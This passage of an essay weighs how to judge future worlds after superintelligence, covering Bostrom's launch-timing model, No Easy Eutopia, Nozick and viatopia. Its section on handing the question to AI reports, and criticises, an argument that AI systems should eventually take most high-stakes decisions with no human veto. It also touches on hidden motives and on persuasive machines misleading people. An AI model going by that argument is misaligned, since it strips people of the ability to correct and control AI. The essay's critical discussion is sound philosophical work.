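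Suppose that a near future looks 10 points better than today, with a standard error of 5, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that our estimate is within 5 points of the truth. A far future looks 40 points better, with a standard error of 30. We should move both estimates towards what we would have expected before looking at either future in detail, and only then compare them. This is because an estimate can be high either because the future is good or because we have made an error, and large errors are more common when the standard error is large.

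Suppose we would have expected each of them to be about as good as today, give or take 10 points. More exactly, our prior belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation *s* of 10. If *e* is the standard error, the revised estimate is

original estimate × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

This gives 10 × 100/125 = 8 for the near future and 40 × 100/1,000 = 4 for the far future. The near future now ranks higher, although it looked much less attractive at first.

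The result depends heavily on *s*. If we set it at 10, we are assuming that about two-thirds of distant futures are within 10 points of today's world. This is hard to believe about worlds in which people can redesign their own minds, since these could include both the grey room and something far better than Future A. If we use a standard deviation of 60 for the far future, its revised estimate is

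40 × 3,600/4,500 = 32,

which is four times that of the near one. The two are equal when the far future's *s* is 15. So the case for staying near doesn't follow just from our being bad at judging distant worlds. We also have to believe that distant worlds don't differ very much in value.

Gaus's own model makes that belief hard to hold. If institutions interact strongly, distant arrangements should vary widely, and some will be much better than anything nearby. But the same interactions make distant arrangements hard to judge, and we may have underestimated our errors. If *s* is 60 and the far future's standard error is really 120, its revised estimate falls to 8 and it loses its lead.

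We might also doubt that distant futures are on average as good as today's world. Most ways of redesigning a mind could be bad by present values, just as most random changes to a watch would break it. If we expect the typical distant future to be 20 points worse than today, the revised estimate for ours falls from 32 to 28. If we also return to a standard deviation of 10, it falls to −14.

The higher estimate can still be a poor reason to take an irreversible step. Even with an estimate of 32, the far future has about a 12% chance of being worse than today and about a 19% chance of being worse than the near future, assuming our errors about the two futures are unrelated. The calculation gives only the average result, so we still have to decide how much risk to accept.

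### How far a wonderful world could fall short

With Sen's method, we can judge that one future is better than another without knowing how much better things could be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that there may be a great deal of room for improvement. They judge futures impartially, not only by what would be good for present humans.

They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if its value is at least 0.9. These values are based on comparing futures with gambles. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

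Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There are no wars, nature is flourishing, and hardly any animals suffer. Many people would consider this about as good as a world could be. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could contain a flaw that none of its inhabitants notice. It might deny rights to digital minds that deserve them, or have far fewer people than it should. Its inhabitants might pursue achievement when only pleasure matters, or the reverse. They point out that from many moral perspectives today's world contains an enormous wrong, such as factory farming, abortion or the loss of religious faith. These views can't all be right, but a society evidently can do great wrong without most of its members seeing it.

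They use a simple model to explain how one flaw could matter so much. In the model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If four out of five factors score 1 and the other scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. Even a future that scores 0.8 on all five is worth 0.33.

To see how common good futures would be, they suppose that each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034. In this example they treat the 99.9th percentile, worth about 0.48, as the best feasible future. Only about 1.6% of futures are worth at least half that much.

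The result depends on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead, about 69% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile, so we need to know whether the things we value multiply or add up. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who has everything she could want except that she suffers from severe depression. Her well-being may be closer to an average person's than to the happiest person's. This is a good reason to multiply by mental health, but it is less clear that a happy and free world would lose nearly all its value because its people were too alike.

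The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right would probably do better on the others. In the extreme case where all five always had the same score, about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, which is eight times the original figure but still a small minority.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is surprisingly hard to build a plausible moral theory on the easygoing view that most of these factors don't matter as long as people can live as they wish. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a civilization that fills only our galaxy achieves about one part in 20 billion of the value it could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

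The obvious remedy is to set a limit on how much value a civilization can have. But if we limit the good and the bad separately and then add the results, a vast civilization can lose most of its value through a tiny proportion of suffering, because that proportion is still a large amount. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the theory is easygoing but has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would be as bad as extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

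These are serious objections to easygoing theories of what is impartially best, but they are weaker against someone who only wants to know what would be good by present values. Most people today would surely choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a coin toss between something better and extinction. On the definition used in *No Easy Eutopia*, this means they value that utopia at more than 0.5. They may be morally mistaken, but that is a separate question from what they value. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that it "seems bizarre" to prefer even a very slim chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed future that is extraordinarily good, but they still conclude that we should be fussy.

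If we are unsure which theory is right, we might average their scores. *No Easy Eutopia* compares a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, to an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe option wins easily if we set the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future to be the same for every theory. It wins narrowly if we scale every theory's scores to be equally spread out. The ambitious option wins easily if we instead match the theories in pairs by what they seem to have in common. We had the same trouble putting our scores and those of the people in B on a common scale.

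All these fractions also apply to futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open whether people might make one, and separately discuss whether reflection would lead people to agree on what to aim for.

Sen could accept all of this, since knowing about Everest still doesn't help us rank Kilimanjaro against McKinley. But knowing how good the future could be does help us decide whether to keep looking for better options. If A and B are both about a hundredth as good as the best possible future, we would do better to spend our time looking for other futures than choosing carefully between these two.

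### A comparison made for people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares futures without describing the best one. It scores each possible launch date by how much life people who already exist can expect to have. In the simplest version, launching at once beats never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. That limit assumes medicine would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If medicine extended it to only 60, Bostrom calculates that the limit would be about 33%.

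The choice is more realistic if people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now, which is 1/40, and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The danger of a launch falls at a constant rate *r*. We can rearrange Bostrom's formula to show that people should wait until the probability of disaster has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

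If safety research removes 10% of the danger each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the result is about 19%. At that level of danger, waiting another year would reduce the risk of disaster by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during the year, most of whom would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal. If the danger starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 19%.

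Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. These are the waiting times he finds when safety research removes 10% of the danger each year:

| What the model counts | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life is also twice as good after a launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
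| Each extra year is also worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

If the initial risk is only 5%, all four versions recommend launching at once. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. In many cases he therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly managed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military projects, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

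Even among present people, the best launch date varies. Bostrom notes that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch. He also considers the view that a life is full at about seventy and further years add little, which would favour waiting longer, but he suspects that people who hold it are really thinking of frailty and loneliness. We drew the same distinction when interpreting the Americans who said they wouldn't want to live to 120. In a study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that many old people value more life highly, although the patients weren't considering lives extended by a thousand years.

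Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. In the discussion below the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he hadn't done. The model considers only present people's interest in long and pleasant lives, so it leaves out a lot if we want to judge by everything they value.

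We can estimate how much this matters. Count a person's remaining life without superintelligence as 1 unit of value, and let *L* be the value to her of the long life it would bring. Let *H* be the value she places on humanity continuing after her, and assume that it would continue without superintelligence. She should accept an immediate launch over none at all if the risk is below

(*L* − 1) / (*L* + *H*).

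In Bostrom's simplest model, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, so *L* is 35. He leaves out *H*, which makes it 0, and the limit is 97%. Someone who thinks the long life would be only three times as good as her present one has a limit of 67%. If she also values humanity's survival at 7 units, her limit is 20%. This limit depends only on her own present values, and she doesn't have to give possible future people any claim of their own.

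Commenters disagreed about how large *H* is for most people. One argued that it is small, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. The second commenter added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a chance of just over 3% would have been enough to justify the gamble.

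In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes some of the same criticisms. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He hasn't surveyed anyone, but a survey would be easy enough to run. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

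Bostrom says people can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice, much as a patient can ask about the risks of surgery before deciding whether to have it. But a patient decides only for herself. If one woman would accept at most a 20% risk from superintelligence and her neighbour would accept up to 97%, launching it would expose both of them to the same risk.

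## Leaving the question to later reflection

The two neighbours might still agree about what to do first. If neither is sure how much she values a very long life or humanity's survival, both may want to postpone the choice until people understand it better. We would then ask which conditions would put later people in a good position to find out which future is best.

Carlsmith thinks we should spend little time now on the details of utopia and leave them to a much wiser and safer species than ours is at present. He thinks our job is to protect the chance that someone will build it, working from only a rough idea of how good it could be. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

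This reframing does fairly well on our three checks. We have evidence about what helps people reason and cooperate, an answer could change what we do now, and we can easily identify what the new question leaves out (what a good future would look like). But Carlsmith doesn't say how anyone would know when our species had become wise enough, or who would then speak for it.

### Founding and leaving communities

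In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks his readers to imagine one society that would suit Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, the Buddha and their own parents. He finds it incredible that one kind of community could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which anyone may found a community on any principles, as long as nobody has to join and everyone may leave. A commune could require its members to share their income, but it couldn't stop them from leaving.

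Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, Nozick thinks his framework would be the best way to discover it. The framework uses a filter, which starts with many candidate societies and removes the bad ones. The alternative is to design the ideal society in advance and then build it, which he compares to cavemen sitting down to plan the best society for all time. Building a filter usually takes less knowledge than designing an ideal society, because we only need to know some of the things we want to avoid. People do the filtering by leaving communities they dislike. Others copy and modify the successful ones, and they can revive a rejected idea if circumstances change.

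Nozick admits that leaving is harder in practice. People may not know what other communities are like, and some leaders will try to keep them ignorant. Moving costs money, and someone who has spent her life in a community has a fair complaint if it changes its rules and tells her to go. He suggests that people could sign a contract when they join that would entitle them to compensation for such changes.

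A solved world would make moving easy, but it could also stop the filter from working. A community that can redesign minds can remove its members' wish to leave, so the grey room would never lose a resident. Someone would have to prevent this and decide which changes of taste to allow. Nozick claims that his framework is equivalent to the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this. Whoever is right about ordinary societies, a state that also had to protect people's ability to want to leave would have to do much more than the minimal state.

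### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which people, safe from calamity, debate what a good life is and which society would be best. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places this period after humanity has made itself safe and before it sets out to achieve its potential. Nozick's communities can go on experimenting forever, but the long reflection is supposed to lead to an answer.

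On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether this might be dangerous, because if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years could return us to the average. MacAskill agreed that values drawn again at random would probably be worse than ours, since we could easily have missed out on democracy or the abolition of slavery. But he denied that moral progress is generally a random walk, because many forces influence what people believe.

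The objection also conflates two kinds of luck. If each era's values were independent of the previous era's, we should expect a lucky era to be followed by a more ordinary one. A random walk has no such tendency, since someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right is as likely to move further from her starting point as to move back towards it. Values that changed in this way could still drift far from what we now care about within a thousand years.

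MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of "viatopia". In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he uses the term for a temporary state in which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state, and he thinks we could interpret Nozick's framework as another. He compares viatopia to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. He contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

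A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

In a footnote, he gives a more exact definition. On the scale from *No Easy Eutopia*, with the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0, a viatopia is a society with an expected value of at least 0.5. Suppose a society has a probability *p* of reaching the best feasible future, and will otherwise reach one worth 0.1. It is a viatopia if

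*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5,

so *p* must be at least about 44%. By this definition, a society that faces a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction also qualifies. So does one that has irreversibly settled on a future worth 0.5. Neither is a safe place to stop and think, so MacAskill's list describes what he wants better than the definition does.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, MacAskill discussed who should decide. He wants power to be widely distributed, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep them even after reflecting. People with total power also rarely hear equals disagree with them, which is what makes other people reconsider. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which in his view locked in a way of deliberating and left room for experiment.

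| Proposal | What must stay open | Who decides | When deciding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's advice | The chance of a profoundly good future | A wiser and safer species | He doesn't say |
| Nozick's framework | Founding and leaving communities | Each person, for herself | Never |
| The long reflection | Any future that reflection might favour | Those who take part in the debate | When they have worked out which society is best |
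| Viatopia | A wide range of futures, including near-best ones | Many people, with no single actor in charge | MacAskill treats this as an open question |

One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that a viatopia should never end, because any final answer might turn out to be narrower than it seemed. A permanent viatopia would protect people from a premature decision, but it would also rule out any good future that depends on a lasting commitment.

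### Can the question wait?

We can't choose a process for later reflection without using some of our values, so we still have to answer part of the original question. Nozick concedes that his framework won't suit people who want to force everyone into one pattern of life. It also won't satisfy those who want all of humanity to unite in a common task, because anyone may decline to join. A believer who thinks the truth has already come by revelation may not want the question settled by the better argument. Even keeping options open isn't neutral, since most present people would like to rule out slavery forever.

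The best reply is that people can agree on a process without agreeing on where it should lead. Nozick points out that someone who hopes to persuade the whole world to adopt her way of life can support his framework, and so can someone who only wants a village where she can practise it. This reply works well for peace and knowledge, which help with almost any goal, but less well for abundance. A nurse who values being needed could stop being needed on the way to viatopia, before anyone had reflected on whether being needed was worth keeping.

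Some choices also have to be made before the reflection is over. Parents can't wait for it to finish before teaching their children what matters, and if one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals have to respond. We can reduce this problem by sorting choices by how hard they are to undo and how much harm a delay would do. For example, a society could eradicate malaria at once and put off redesigning the tastes of newborn children. But the launch of superintelligence may be both urgent and irreversible, in which case people have to decide using the values they already have.

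Present humans might also die before the answer arrives. Suppose a woman gives Future A 80 points. She doesn't know whether to count the 40 points for free growth in Future B, so she thinks B is equally likely to be worth 50 or 90. That is 70 on average, and if she had to choose now, she would choose A. If she waits until reflection has settled the matter, she will choose A half the time and B the other half, for an average of

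0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 85.

So waiting is worth 5 points to her. But if she counts only a future she lives to see, she should wait only if her chance of surviving until then is above 80/85, or about 94%. Bostrom assumes a yearly risk of death of 1/40 for people alive today, and at that rate she should wait less than two and a half years.

A society that waits could still cure diseases and slow ageing, and leave people's minds unaltered while it reflects. Many present people would then live to hear the answer and could help to find it. I think this is the most attractive form of the proposal for anyone asking what would be good for present humans. It doesn't help those who die before the medicine is ready, though most of them also care about what happens after their deaths, so they have some reason to wait even for an answer they won't hear. And if only superintelligence can provide the medicine,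 people have to decide whether to launch it before they can follow this plan.

The people who finish reflecting may share few values with those who started. If each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before, only about 8% of ours will be left after fifty generations, even if every generation approves of the next. They might therefore settle on an answer that is wrong for us, even if it is right for them.

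Our descendants don't have to share our values to answer questions about them. A vet can work out what is good for a horse without sharing the horse's tastes. If we leave good records, our descendants may be able to judge better than we can which future would have been good for people alive in 2026, by what those people cared about. But they would have less reason to act on the answer, since they might find that future boring.

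### Handing the question to AI

AI systems might be able to answer the question much sooner than our descendants. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects that AI systems could be more virtuous than people because developers can build them with moral aims. He thinks they could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid change.

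He wants these systems to keep revising their values instead of preserving ours. If there are objective moral truths, the systems should find and follow them. If there are none, they should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of us would come to hold one theory of population ethics, 30% another and 20% a third, the systems would decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided in those shares.

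Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. He guesses that a world not guided by moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best. These guesses are about what is best impartially, and he bases them largely on the enormous number of happy digital minds that could exist. A present human who would be content with Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia has no reason to rate these futures the same way.

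He doesn't want to hand over control yet. People would first need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden motives. The systems would also need stable preferences, skill at philosophy, a willingness to change their minds for good reasons, and a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company.

The obvious objection is that this would disenfranchise humans. He replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that the quality of decisions may matter rather than who makes them. He adds that if digital minds come to outnumber humans, keeping them out of power would disenfranchise far more beings, and that AI systems that reason well about morality would notice if it were wrong to take decisions away from humans. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and the AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

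Voters can remove their representatives, which weakens the comparison with them. He would ideally like a legal process through which humans could take back control, at least if the handover came early. But he opposes giving humans a veto over particular decisions, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The argument about digital minds may be good from an impartial point of view, but it doesn't show that present humans would be better off. The deal over the solar system does the most for them, but it leaves our original question open, because they would still have to decide what kind of life to lead there.

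The blogger croissanthology, in *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, considers a more modest form of delegation and is undecided about it. Human discussion hasn't achieved much, since it is hard to find a case where Bostrom, Alexander or Hanson changed the others' minds. If people can't put their own values into words, asking an AI may be their only hope. But croissanthology also finds this cowardly, because we may want to preserve our courage in the face of hard problems and might lose it by handing over the hardest one.

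How much it matters that humans work out the answer themselves depends on why we want it. We sometimes value doing a thing ourselves, as a climber does when she turns down a helicopter ride, and sometimes just want the result, as when we need a cure. Choosing a future for billions of people seems closer to needing a cure. A person may still want to work out for herself how to live, and she can do that after a machine has helped to rule out disasters. Machines could also propose futures and point out contradictions, leaving humans to judge the results if they are able to.

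### Recognising a good answer

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Few people could factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. A chess beginner who can't follow Magnus Carlsen's moves can still see that he has won, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a future is good.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes to test the adviser instead. We could design benchmarks for philosophy and ask professional philosophers whether a system is better at it than the best humans. Once we trusted its ability, we could ask it whether there are moral truths and what they are. Such tests might show that a system argues well, but philosophers who argue well still disagree about what is good, so a system could pass and be wrong. He also expects the right moral view to look bizarre to us, so we couldn't reject an answer just because it seemed strange.

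He suggests that governments could require the leading companies' systems to agree on a plan before giving them power. The main aim is to stop any one company from promoting its own interests, but agreement could also be evidence that the plan is good. Suppose three systems each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But if they learned from the same texts and always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single system's answer.

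Nozick gives a reason to be more hopeful about our own judgment. He says we can rarely list all the exceptions to a moral rule in advance, but we can often recognise one when we meet it. Similarly, a person might recognise a good future that she could never have described. This is most likely to work for a future fairly close to what she knows, and a persuasive machine might convince her that she had recognised a good future when she hadn't. She could ask the machine to argue as well as it can for the opposite answer too. If she finds both cases equally convincing, her conviction is no evidence for either. She could also reject any answer in favour of the grey room and ask volunteers to try the others on a small scale, as long as they are free to leave and nobody has altered their minds.

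People using these tests will still make mistakes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposed futures are good by present values, and that people accept 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They will accept 6 good futures and 9 bad ones, so most of the futures they accept will be bad. If those futures then have to pass a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, on average 3.6 good futures and 0.9 bad ones will remain. Four out of five of the remaining futures are good, but nearly two-thirds of the original good ones have been rejected. People who only want a good future can tolerate that loss, but people who want the best one may have rejected it because it was too strange.
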